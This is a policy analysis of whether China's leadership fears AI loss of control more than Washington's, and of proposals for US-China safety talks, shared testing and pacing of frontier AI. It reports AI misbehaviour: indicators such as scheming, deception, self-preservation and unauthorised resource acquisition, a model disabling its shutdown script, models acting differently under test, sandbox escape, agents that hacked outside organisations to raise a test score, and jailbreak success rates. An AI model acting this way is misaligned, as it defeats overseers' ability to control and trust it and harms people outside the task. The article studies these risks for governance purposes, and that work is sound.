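# Policy proposals built on the premise that Beijing worries more about AI loss of control than Washington

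## The claim that Beijing worries more, and how it becomes policy advice

The United States and China lead the development of frontier models, the most capable general AI systems at any given time. Scientists and officials in both countries have warned of a future loss of control, in which people could no longer reliably oversee, correct or stop such systems. Since about 2024, a number of Western analysts have argued that China's leaders fear this more than American leaders do, and have based advice for Washington on that claim. Some want the US government to approach Beijing on safety, some want the two governments to agree on things AI must never do, and some see Chinese concern as a bargaining chip.

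From here on, "the premise" means the claim that China's leadership worries more about loss of control than the US leadership does. Two similar claims are easy to confuse with it. The weak form of the premise is that Beijing is worried enough to talk or cooperate, whatever Washington thinks. The concession claim is that Beijing would give something up because of its worry, such as a release date, a military use of AI or a point in a trade dispute.

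Evidence that Beijing worries more than Washington is often no evidence that Beijing worries a lot, or that it would make concessions. If Washington were complacent, Beijing could be the more worried capital and still hardly worried. Beijing could also be badly frightened and concede nothing, because it feared falling behind even more or because it thought the dangerous laboratories were all in California. Most policy advice does not depend on which capital worries more. An American official who wants a safety hotline needs someone in Beijing who will answer it, and one who wants to trade chips for safety measures needs to know what Beijing would agree to in return. Yet commentary often asserts the comparison, probably because readers find it more interesting when a claim contradicts the familiar picture of a careful West and a reckless China.

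### What the Chinese term covers

The Chinese term for loss of control, 失控 (*shikong*), is broader than the English one. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) cites Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who observed that the Chinese have many different definitions of it. The think tank adds that a government can always find ways to refuse to agree on a definition, which makes the range of meanings a practical problem for negotiators.

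In *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), published by Tsinghua University's security studies centre (CISS), Li Qiang, a scholar of military law and not the Chinese premier, found no established definition of "loss of control" in the Chinese literature on AI. He defined an AI system as out of control when it fails to operate in line with the objectives humans intended, or when humans cannot effectively oversee it and intervene. The second condition is close to the English sense, but the first is much broader. For example, a warehouse robot that keeps stacking boxes in the wrong aisle would count as out of control even though anyone can switch it off.

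Li also applied *shikong* to terrorists using AI to learn how to make nuclear, biological, chemical or missile weapons, which English-speaking specialists would call misuse. He took that example from China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which also describes AI that acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with humanity for control. So an official who promises to prevent *shikong* may mean a runaway superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field), a faulty product, or terrorists using AI to learn how to make weapons.

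Related words can also refer to the Party's authority. "Controllable" (可控, *kekong*) has long been a slogan of Chinese AI policy, and DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* noted that it may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. *Anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". As an example of what that ambiguity can hide, the China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) cited standards released in March 2025 by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet regulator. The standards were issued in the name of AI safety but encode the Party's existing regime of information control.

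A plainer example is a signed essay on six categories of AI risk that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published in September 2026. Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, pointed out that Chen began with political security. Chen warned that hostile forces could use synthetic audio and video to sharpen social divisions, and that a convincing fake of a senior leader could set off unrest. He proposed stronger Party leadership and tighter governance of data and online information, but not slower development. Lee, who works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, asked whose control Xi Jinping means when he calls for "human control" of AI. Lee concluded that Americans argue about safety against speed, while the Chinese mostly argue about control against speed.

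When someone uses AI to forge a video that starts a riot, the AI is doing what its user wanted. A government can fear that kind of misuse without having any view about systems that nobody can stop. The two fears do overlap in one respect, as the Center for American Progress stressed, because a rogue system that caused chaos across China would also threaten the Party's rule. But even after Xi's July 2026 speech, which included his first known mention of *shikong* (loss of control) as a risk specific to AI, the DigiChina specialists thought it unclear whether China's leaders were concerned about alignment, the problem of AI systems that pursue goals their makers never intended.

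### Where the premise came from

The best-known early statements of the premise, and the evidence for it, date from 2024 and January 2025. They predate both the 2026 talks and the models that prompted those talks.

Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, argued in 2024 that China's ruling party, being bent on control, would not tolerate AI that nobody could control. He deduced this from the party's interests, which requires no evidence of what anyone in Beijing has said or thought. But the same trait can support the opposite conclusion, because a state confident in its control may think it can handle a rogue system. According to The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), China could simply shut the system down, cut off the internet and detain whoever was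 responsible.

In August 2024 The Economist asked in a headline whether Xi was an "AI doomer", slang for someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe, and described a Chinese elite divided on the matter. The same month, Sheehan (2024) gave a fuller account of the evidence in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, tracing the concern from scientists into government documents. Wen Gao, the director of a major laboratory and the only scientist to have led a Politburo study session on AI, co-wrote a paper in 2021 on the "intelligence explosion", in which a system improves itself until it far surpasses human abilities. Gao and his co-authors expected catastrophe unless people took sufficient countermeasures. In September 2021 an expert committee of the science ministry called for AI to always remain under human control, and in October 2023 Xi used nearly the same words in his Global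 AI Governance Initiative.

In July 2024, the Party's Third Plenum, a meeting of top leaders that sets economic and social policy for years ahead, called for oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI. Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, noted that this call appeared in a subsection on public safety, after food and drug safety and biosecurity, while AI-generated content was mentioned briefly elsewhere. He therefore read *anquan* here as protection against large-scale threats to the public, and was confident that the aim was not censorship. The follow-up documents were less clear. An official explainer discussed jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations, while an op-ed in the People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, came much closer to Western concerns about frontier systems.

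All this supports the weak form of the premise. Sheehan compared two fears among Chinese leaders, writing that they remained "just as, if not more, worried" about falling further behind the United States, but he did not compare Beijing's worry with Washington's. He named as a sign to watch for a Chinese counterpart to the AI safety institutes that the American and British governments had founded in 2023. A similar body, the China AI Safety and Development Association, appeared in February 2025. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) called its emergence a pivotal moment for the country's governance of frontier AI.

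For some readers, a remark by Ding Xuexiang, a member of the seven-man Politburo Standing Committee and China's top science and technology official, seemed to settle whether Beijing worries more. At Davos in January 2025, the newsletter AI Safety in China reported, Ding likened unchecked global competition in AI to a "gray rhino", a highly probable danger that people neglect, and said that China would not engage in reckless competition. He also compared AI to motorway driving, where nobody can accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work. That comparison deserves as much attention as the first, because it presents safety as a way to go faster. His warning was also about competition between countries, which China, in second place, has reason to dislike whether or not it fears losing control of AI.

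Chinese statements have since become stronger. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects them up to Xi's July speech. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) covers a November essay in the Party journal *Qiushi* on AI as a possible threat to human survival.

### The opposite view, and the trouble with measuring worry

The opposite view was popular before this premise was. In 2023, Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley argued in Foreign Affairs that China was the more likely source of an AI catastrophe, because of its lax approach to technological hazards and its record of mishandling crises. Their evidence was about how Chinese institutions behave when something goes wrong, so it doesn't contradict the premise, which is about what leaders fear. Chinese leaders could be worried about AI and still preside over a system that hides accidents from them.

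A cruder view of China, as the rival in an AI race, had more influence in Washington. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traced how technology companies promoted this race through newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. The investor Marc Andreessen, in an essay against AI safety regulation, described Chinese global dominance as the greatest single risk of AI. People who start from this view will consider talk of Chinese caution naive or a trick.

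To decide between these views, one could compare what each side says, as *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) does with public statements by officials, senior academics and company experts. For China, Wasil and Durgin began with the usual term for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that would match human experts across most fields, then widened the search to terms such as "existential risk" and "alignment". They found experts in both countries worried about AGI, intelligence explosions and systems that escape human control. Their Chinese material included the Gao paper and a national standards committee's instruction to treat with caution any model able to deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself. The committee also listed content against "core Socialist values" among the main security risks, a category that appeared in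 none of the American statements they collected. Their American material included a congressman's statement that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction was too high to ignore.

This is useful evidence that concern exists on both sides, but it doesn't help test whether Beijing worries more than Washington. The two researchers looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risks and set aside the debate over how likely those risks are, so they were almost certain to find concern wherever they looked. They said that their method was subjective and that they couldn't access private discussions.

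It is also hard to tell whether prominent Chinese experts mean what they say. They may repeat a message on instruction, as Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* conceded, or may want a place among a global class of farsighted scientists. But where the top leadership has not yet settled its line, intellectuals have a good deal of freedom, and what they choose to say is some indication of what they think. For example, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the committee behind the 2021 principles, sorted AI risks into three kinds in an interview in the newsletter Pekingnology and picked out loss of control as the most concerning. His statement is some evidence of concern, but it is the view of an adviser rather than the leadership.

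Opinion polls are a worse guide. More than 85% of Chinese respondents see AI as more beneficial than harmful, against less than 45% of Americans, according to Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which Qian cited in an essay for the magazine Asterisk. These figures don't show that Beijing is less worried about loss of control, because the respondents do not govern China and were answering a question about AI's benefits and harms in general. For the same reasons, American pessimism doesn't show that Washington is more worried.

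Qian doubts that the polls even capture the public mood. People learned from the mass layoffs of the 1990s, when more than 24 million state-sector workers lost their jobs, to treat every large change as the last bus, which they must board or be left behind for good. Someone who thinks this way will praise AI and pay for a course in it while also being frightened of it, and a poll question about benefits cannot separate the enthusiasm from the fear. Public feeling can still reach the leadership in other ways. Sheehan, in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, described a Party increasingly worried about its citizens' fear of losing their jobs to AI. That fear is real and politically important, but it concerns unemployment rather than loss of control.

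### From the premise to advice

Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, set out a piece of reasoning that he often hears from people in the field. America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control; it cannot slow down unless China does; China won't; therefore America can't. People who invoke the premise are usually attacking the assertion that China won't. Their own reasoning, with the steps written out, goes roughly like this:

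1. The Chinese Communist Party's core interest is to stay in power.
2. An AI system that nobody could stop would endanger that power.
3. China's leaders see this and are worried (the weak form). Because they prize control more than American leaders do, they are the more worried side (the premise).
4. A government that fears an outcome will accept costs to prevent it (the concession claim).
5. Washington should therefore put an offer or a demand about AI safety to Beijing.

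The policy advice barely depends on the comparison in step 3. The Center for American Progress reasoned from the Party's wish to keep power to a recommendation for talks without making that comparison, and held that the two sides need only understand how severe the risks are.

The rest of step 3 is also open to doubt, because it requires leaders who think uncontrollable AI is possible. Sheehan told Thompson that Americans fit every safety incident and every solved mathematics problem into a story about AGI approaching, whereas China's political leaders evaluate new evidence without that conclusion in mind. After a bad accident, such leaders could quickly come to fear losing control of AI, or they could treat the accident as a cybersecurity problem.

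Step 4 looks weakest, because a government that fears AI can respond in ways other than making concessions. Chen's response was more Party control at home. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers who can rely on American work on alignment and security. A company that expects to get safety work from abroad has little reason to fund its own. Lee judged that officials and scientists who focus on frontier risks have far less authority than the security and industrial bureaucracies. Those bureaucracies are working to a target of more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The Center for American Progress suspected that the Party feels it has control of its own laboratories and is most afraid of an American one that rushes out a model under pressure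 from investors. If so, Beijing has good reason to ask for American restraint but little reason to offer its own.

The advice at step 5 is of three kinds: outreach, red lines and leverage. Outreach includes sharing safety methods and asking Beijing about pacing, which means deliberately moderating the speed of frontier development so that safety work can keep up. Steven Kelly, Mark Beall and Karson Elmgren went to China for this kind of outreach in spring 2026, as private researchers. They wrote in *Ahead of Beijing* (2026) that they made the American case on loss of control and listened to their counterparts. Such a trip makes sense if Beijing is open to persuasion, but it would be odd if everyone were sure that Beijing already worried more than Washington.

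Red lines are AI behaviours or uses that the parties agree must not occur, with or without a penalty. Because each government has to accept a limit, proposals for red lines rely on the concession claim, but only slightly when the line forbids something neither side wants to do anyway.

Leverage proposals use Chinese concern to obtain something, for example through linkage, which makes a concession in one field, such as chip exports, depend on a concession in another, such as AI safety. This family of proposals depends most on the concession claim. It is also the only one for which it matters somewhat which government worries more, because the side that wants an agreement less can usually hold out for better terms, so if Washington is more worried, Beijing has the leverage.

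## Sharing safety methods without bargaining

In the most modest form of outreach, specialists from both sides would meet regularly to explain how they test AI models for dangers and reduce the ones they find. Neither government would give anything up or trade a safety measure for chips, tariffs or a matching promise, so this proposal doesn't depend on the concession claim.

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, called this "AI safety in parallel". Each side adopts safety measures for its own reasons and does not make them conditional on what the other does. For example, a government that tests models for the ability to design a new pathogen does so because an outbreak would kill its own citizens, and it would have the same reason to test if the other government stopped.

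Sheehan thinks that binding, enforceable agreements are probably out of reach for now, and that the most important decisions will be domestic. Talks could still help the two governments spread better methods and learn what each other is doing about safety. Leaders who know nothing about the other side's testing will assume that it has abandoned safety to win, which gives them a reason to hurry too.

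A Chinese official can easily claim to take a risk very seriously, but a long technical conversation often makes it obvious whether anyone on the Chinese side has thought hard about it, so Sheehan does not ask Americans to believe Chinese assurances. Sheehan concedes that having thought hard about a risk doesn't guarantee action. A well-prepared delegation shows that some people in the Chinese system understand a danger, but it is weak evidence that the leadership will spend money on it.

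He opposes bargaining because the models keep changing, so safety work never ends, and a government that did it only as a favour to a rival would do it badly. If Chinese officials want to talk only about trading safety for chips, he would have the Americans walk away.

### What the two sides would discuss

Knight and Singer (2026), in *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, proposed two topics: a shared understanding of risk, and best practices for reducing it. On risk, they would settle for agreement on a few severe dangers that plainly threaten both countries. They cite gene editing as a precedent. In 2018, the Chinese researcher He Jiankui revealed that twins had been born with genes he had secretly altered. After an outcry from scientists abroad, the Chinese government punished him and outlawed such editing without authorisation, and many of its rules now match Western ones, at least on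 paper. The precedent is encouraging but easy to overrate, because neither government saw edited babies as something great powers should compete over.

Best practices cover testing and safeguards. The two countries could compare how they organise red teams (groups that attack a model to find its weaknesses) and how they use other language models for some of the attacks. They could also compare experiments in which people of varying skill try to make a dangerous compound in a secure laboratory, some with help from an AI model and some with published literature alone. Knight and Singer would have them discuss laboratory security and harmless substitutes for the compound, but not the methods experts use to get the model to help. On safeguards, the countries would discuss tools that sit outside a model, such as content filters, but nothing that requires access to its inner workings.

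Americans have a selfish reason to want safety methods shared. According to US government research that Knight and Singer cited, a 2025 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which anyone can download, accepted malicious instructions 12 times more often than leading American models. Standard tricks for getting round safety controls drew harmful responses from it 94% of the time, compared with 8% for comparable American systems.

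But China can only share methods it has, and Knight and Singer said it must build more technical capacity. It has made some progress. In 2025, Shanghai AI Lab, a large state-backed institute, tested 18 language models in seven areas of extreme risk. Yet only five of ten leading Chinese developers reported safety test results with any release over the past year, according to figures from the safety organisation Concordia AI cited in a Jewish World Review column. China has more to offer on regulation. Sheehan pointed to its system of compulsory registration and testing, which he thinks did not dramatically slow innovation. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) suggested that Americans could learn from China's rules on reporting AI incidents.

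The most detailed design for the talks came in July 2026 from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, adopted Sheehan's idea of parallel action and proposed a short list of risks:

- AI that helps people carry out cyberattacks
- AI that makes biological, chemical or nuclear weapons easier to build or use
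- unreliable AI, whose false statements, defective code or bad advice could do catastrophic harm to critical infrastructure

Loss of control is not on the list. It is covered only indirectly, because the methods to be shared include alignment and ways of keeping a model inside a safe environment. A Chinese official could therefore attend for years without believing that an AI system might escape its operators.

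Sheehan would go further and have the two sides share ways to test whether a model can deliberately evade human control. At a Brookings event in October 2026, covered in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), he raised the problem of models that behave differently once they recognise a test. He also asked how to build sandboxes (sealed environments for running a model) that a model cannot escape.

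### What the documents have in common

Before the current talks, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, looked for topics that the two countries already understood in similar ways. In April 2024 they collected 44 policy and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, and read them line by line in the original languages. They labelled 430 relevant passages by the risk or governance method each concerned. Two researchers then separately rated the overlap on each topic and settled disagreements by discussion.

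| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; systems nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
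| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; information disclosure; controls on inputs; liability; pilots and testbeds |

On this evidence, reliability is a promising topic, and privacy and legal liability are poor ones. Siddiqui and colleagues recommended that the governments discuss tests for capabilities that matter to national security and ways to keep advanced models away from terrorists and criminals. They would treat reliability as ordinary product safety and leave it to technical standards bodies.

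The "moderate" rating for dangerous capabilities averages over very different levels of overlap. The overlap on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons was quite strong, although a Chinese state think tank classified hazardous chemicals as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. On models that act autonomously, copy themselves or evade human oversight, Siddiqui and colleagues found some Chinese concern but far more discussion in the American documents. That counts against the premise that Beijing worries more than Washington about loss of control, at least for early 2024.

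The study is only modest evidence, however. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from an executive order by President Biden that President Trump has since rescinded, so the study is a poor guide to what Washington thinks now. It also measured agreement, which the researchers acknowledged is different from usefulness. Two governments that already define reliability the same way, for example, may have little to teach each other about it.

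### Who attends, and the failure in Geneva

The two governments held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and it achieved very little. Advocates of new talks mostly blame the choice of delegates. MacCarthy and Schonander write that the Americans sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. The conversation drifted into politics and trade. Singer (2026) adds in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the Americans had come to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese wanted the United States to lift its export controls, the limits on selling advanced chips, chipmaking tools or AI models to China.

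The list of agencies complicates this account. Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, recorded that the Chinese delegation included the science and industry ministries and the internet regulator as well as diplomats. Those ministries may have sent people who knew little about AI models. But the delegates may also have been competent enough and had instructions to talk about chips, in which case better engineers would not have saved the meeting. In their statements afterwards, the United States raised China's misuse of AI, and China criticised American "restrictions and pressures".

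The choice of delegates still matters, because someone who has never tested a model can't explain how to do it. MacCarthy and Schonander therefore want each delegation to combine senior officials with technical experts from the relevant agencies. They had heard a rumour that China might send Cai Qi, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee. Someone of that rank could get things done in Beijing, but could also turn a technical exchange into a political occasion. They advise Washington to send someone equally senior and still bring its experts.

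ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* noted that much of the expertise is outside both governments, in company laboratories, universities and safety organisations. Knight and Singer would bring in researchers who are close to government but outside it, for example from the China AI Safety and Development Association. Camp and Bachman found that most participants in existing Track II dialogues, in which researchers and former officials talk without representing their governments, had backgrounds in foreign policy or the military. Those dialogues were therefore short of engineers too, although they seem the natural place for outside experts.

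### What stays off the table

MacCarthy and Schonander would exclude export controls from the talks, so someone who wants tighter controls could support the exchange without contradiction. They cited Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who wants the talks to produce negotiated constraints on AI but agrees that the talks should not cover chips. The official talks have not followed this advice so far. China's commerce ministry announced that the first AI dialogue took place within the trade consultations, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported.

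They would also bar any attempt to make China restrict open models, which anyone can download and modify. Almost all Chinese models are open because Chinese companies want the world to build on them. Beijing would see American pressure to restrict them as an attempt to hold back its industry. The Trump administration also encourages open models in the United States. The two sides could still work on making open models more secure, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

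This exclusion probably makes the talks easier to hold, but it also means that an American delegate under the Brookings design could not press for a delay in publishing a model. Such a delay might have been the most effective precaution for the DeepSeek model that worried Knight and Singer, because a user who downloads a model can remove the safety controls its developer built in.

The last exclusion is Chinese access to American models. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws. It withheld the model from the public but gave selected organisations access so that they could strengthen their defences. The scheme later grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. MacCarthy and Schonander accepted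 that access might help Chinese institutions defend themselves, but agreed with the industry analyst Paul Triolo that the idea was "politically radioactive" in Washington.

Triolo had hoped the talks would set up a way of managing crises and define red lines for uses such as AI-enabled cyberattacks. MacCarthy and Schonander thought this too ambitious for the next phase, and would leave red lines until regular contact had restored some trust. They prefer understandings like the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons. By their account, each side had already adopted that policy for its own reasons, and the two negotiated only when and how to announce it.

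### Taking loss of control to Shanghai and Beijing

In April 2026, Steven Kelly, Mark Beall and Karson Elmgren made a Track II trip to China that was entirely about AI loss of control. They arrived in Shanghai on 22 April, spoke at the Shanghai Forum at Fudan University and the China and Globalization Forum in Beijing, and left Beijing on 28 April. Kelly had served on the National Security Council staff, and Beall had been a Pentagon official responsible for AI strategy.

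Beall drew on Western and Confucian philosophy to argue for restraint. Elmgren explained how people might supervise systems too complex to check unaided, using several layers of monitoring, help from other AI systems, and interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a model.

Kelly presented a method borrowed from intelligence agencies, which watch for early signs of an attack. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, had adapted it to AI. They distinguish an indicator, a kind of behaviour that would be a warning if it occurred, from an indication, a documented case of it. They chose seven indicators:

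- scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals while appearing obedient
- manipulation of users or operators
- deception
- self-preservation, such as avoiding shutdown
- acquiring resources without permission
- competently pursuing the wrong goal, after training in which it looked like the right one
- drift, in which a model gradually becomes less safe while in use

The number and seriousness of the indications set a warning level from 0 to 5. At level 1, researchers have seen the behaviour only in experiments or controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in products in use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator. Level 3 requires a consistent pattern across different products. Level 4 signs include widespread incidents and measurable harm. At level 5, corrective measures no longer work. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues found documented cases of all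 seven indicators.

The method suits an exchange with China because it focuses on what an AI system does. The Chinese word *shikong* can cover terrorism and faulty products as well as machines escaping human control, but two officials who disagree about the word's meaning could still agree on whether a model had disabled its own shutdown script. Its main weakness is that it depends on companies in both countries reporting embarrassing incidents, which they would often rather keep quiet.

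Kelly and colleagues concluded that there was a basis for structured dialogue on loss of control. They argued that cooperating on it was a strategic choice rather than a concession, and that if Americans stayed away, others would write the rules. Their account is encouraging but weak evidence of Chinese opinion, because it doesn't name the people they met or report what those people said.

Elmgren later helped turn the idea into a proposal for governments. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren proposed a standing dialogue modelled on the regular meetings at which the two countries' armed forces discuss safety at sea. The two countries would use it to agree on definitions, share information routinely, set procedures for reporting AI incidents and review incidents afterwards. Godek and Elmgren argued from precedent that such meetings last when they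 are regular, keep to a narrow subject and offer both sides something useful.

### The danger of teaching the tests

The main objection to sharing safety methods is that a test for a dangerous ability can help someone build that ability. Suppose American experts write a test of whether a model can break into computer networks, with practice targets and a way to score each attempt. A developer who wanted a model that was better at hacking could run it on those targets thousands of times and reward it whenever its score went up.

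RAND made the wider case against sharing safety methods in January 2025. Training a model on human ratings of its answers can instil American values or Communist Party ideology equally well. Interpretability research has occasionally inspired more efficient designs, which are especially useful to Chinese companies short of advanced chips. Even a method that only made AI safer could encourage people to use it more dangerously. American officials similarly once declined to share locks for nuclear weapons with Pakistan because they feared that it would become more confident of its control and keep its weapons closer to readiness. RAND granted that Chinese researchers would probably discover most of these techniques themselves, but thought even a few months' lead could be valuable.

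Sheehan replied that the balance between safety and capability gains matters. If a technique would make a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, he wrote, Americans should probably want even their adversaries to adopt it. Where a technical exchange looks too risky, the delegates can move to broader approaches to testing. Knight and Singer similarly proposed sharing how to run tests but not what the tests contain.

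This seems right in principle but hard to apply. Nobody can measure in advance how much safer or more capable a technique will make a model, so Sheehan's percentages illustrate the judgement but don't help anyone make it. They also don't address the point about brakes, which is about how people will use a safer system.

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) made a more systematic attempt in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* They identified four dangers in working with a rival: advancing AI capabilities everywhere, helping the rival catch up, exposing secrets about other technologies, and giving the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a back door in shared software. They assessed four areas of safety research against these dangers and found two relatively suitable for cooperation: verification, meaning ways for one party to check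 that another is keeping an agreement, and shared protocols, such as common standards for reporting incidents. Shared infrastructure and model evaluation looked harder, though they did not advise against cooperating on either.

Singer co-wrote that paper, and testing is central to his proposal with Knight. The two positions are compatible if delegates discuss only the procedure for testing, which is closer to a protocol. But the more they hold back, the less anyone learns. American companies already publish general accounts of their tests, and Siddiqui and colleagues found that the Chinese company Tencent had cited them. The exchange is worthwhile only if a good deal of useful knowledge is both unpublished and safe to share. There probably is some, for example on how to stop a model from detecting that it is being tested, but none of these authors has shown how much.

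### How worried Beijing has to be

These authors rely on the weak form of the premise, that Beijing is worried enough to talk. None of them needs the claim that Beijing worries more than Washington, and some of what they wrote points against it. Singer argued in May 2026 that recognition of the most extreme risks was "no longer one-sided", which implies that the Americans took them seriously first. Knight and Singer wrote that the Chinese government had long concentrated on politically sensitive content and was only now widening its focus.

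The proposals also differ in how worried Beijing has to be. Kelly and colleagues' proposal requires Chinese counterparts who will discuss loss of control in particular. The Brookings list requires only that Beijing fear hackers, terrorists and failing power grids. Sheehan's proposal requires officials who want a serious exchange, whatever their reasons.

Some former American officials would support talks even if Beijing were not worried about losing control of AI. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Jeannette Chu, once the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, argued that dialogue shows Americans where Chinese AI is going and where it is failing. She also spoke of understanding China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. That may be a sound reason for Washington to attend, but it also gives Beijing a good reason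 to send diplomats again instead of engineers.

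## Asking Beijing to help slow frontier AI

Exchanges about testing do not limit how fast laboratories can build AI. In September 2026, shortly before American and Chinese officials were due to hold talks on AI, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, urged the US delegation to go further and ask outright whether China was open to pacing AI development. Although it did not expect a treaty, it wanted the two governments to find out whether both saw loss of control as a real threat, and to start preparing ways to slow development in case human control began to fail.

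### Where the idea came from

Employees of the leading AI companies made pacing a political issue with an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July 2026. A day later it had more than 1,200 signers (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The same month, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had hacked outside organisations during internal tests.

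The signers warned that AI that speeds up AI research could make capabilities grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. Society might then need more time, but every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. According to the text Mowshowitz reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* stressed that the letter called only for the ability to brake if necessary, not for a stop or a pause, and that the signers did not agree with one another.

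Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players would both do better if they cooperated, but each has a reason to defect whatever the other does. Governments have the same problem if slowing down makes everyone safer but whoever carries on gets ahead.

Some calls for pacing were addressed only to companies. On 4 September, for example, the New York State Assembly (2026) posted a letter in which the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged AI laboratories to coordinate, saying this was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. The Center for American Progress addressed its request to the US and Chinese governments.

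### A briefing, then five requests

The think tank wanted the Americans to open the talks with a technical briefing on the July attack by OpenAI's agents, and to let the Chinese delegates ask questions. It cited Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Toner thinks Americans can greatly influence China by honestly showing what they are seeing and what they are doing about it.

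This advice assumes that evidence can increase Chinese concern, whatever its present level. The briefing could fail, because Chinese officials might conclude that American companies are careless rather than that advanced AI is hard to control. It would be more persuasive if it explained why the same thing could happen in China. According to Axios, OpenAI's agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test, and Chinese developers also train their models to score well on tests.

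After the briefing, the Americans would ask about pacing and work towards five results.

The first is an "AI red phone", a line for passing on urgent safety concerns in real time. If an American model escaped and began attacking Chinese networks, Washington could use the line to tell Beijing that nobody had ordered the attack. The think tank admitted that crisis lines between the two countries have a mixed history. Of the requests, this is the easiest for Beijing to accept, because fear of a misunderstanding is reason enough to agree. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi agreed on an AI alert system when they met that month.

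Second, the two sides would define a "genuine security threat" from frontier AI, meaning one serious enough to require steps to pace development. The phrase comes from a Chinese state television post that set out conditions for the talks. The definition would start narrow and could widen later.

This definition would determine when anyone has to slow down. Each government would want wording that covers the other side's behaviour but not its own. Washington accuses Chinese companies of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one to copy it, and could try to have that classed as a security threat. Beijing could reply that distillation is ordinary competition and that American export controls are the hostile act. The Center for American Progress warned both sides not to spend all their time on these two complaints, but it did not propose a definition.

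The third result is a working group that would meet regularly and immediately announce the date of its next meeting. It would include officials, scientists, AI companies and independent safety groups. They would compare how each country already uses testing and restrictions to hold back dangerous models, and explore a Chinese suggestion for joint testing and possible regulation of the most harmful capabilities. The think tank added that Washington would want to consult its allies before seriously considering any joint mechanism.

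The Americans would have had measures of their own to report. Despite its dislike of regulation, the Trump administration had set up what the think tank called a secret, de facto licensing system for frontier models. It had used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks and persuaded OpenAI to agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. But the system exempted Chinese open models, and the administration had not published the rules, which would have been awkward for the Americans if a Chinese delegate had asked to read them.

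Fourth, the two sides would declare research on aligning and controlling models a public good and commit to publishing their latest results. The think tank argued that better control techniques give no country or company a lasting advantage, while secrecy makes it more likely that somebody else will build a model nobody can control. Some American research might therefore be worth publishing even if China published nothing. Chinese developers could use it to make their models safer, and since many of those models are open, people elsewhere would benefit too.

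One-sided publication depends on Chinese engineers reading American papers and using what they find, not on Beijing being worried. The assertion that control techniques bring no lasting advantage is doubtful. A company whose AI agents reliably do what customers ask has a better product to sell, and RAND had already warned that some alignment methods also help build stronger models. The think tank limited its proposal to alignment and control because it worries about China appropriating American technology, but the same technique can improve both control and capability.

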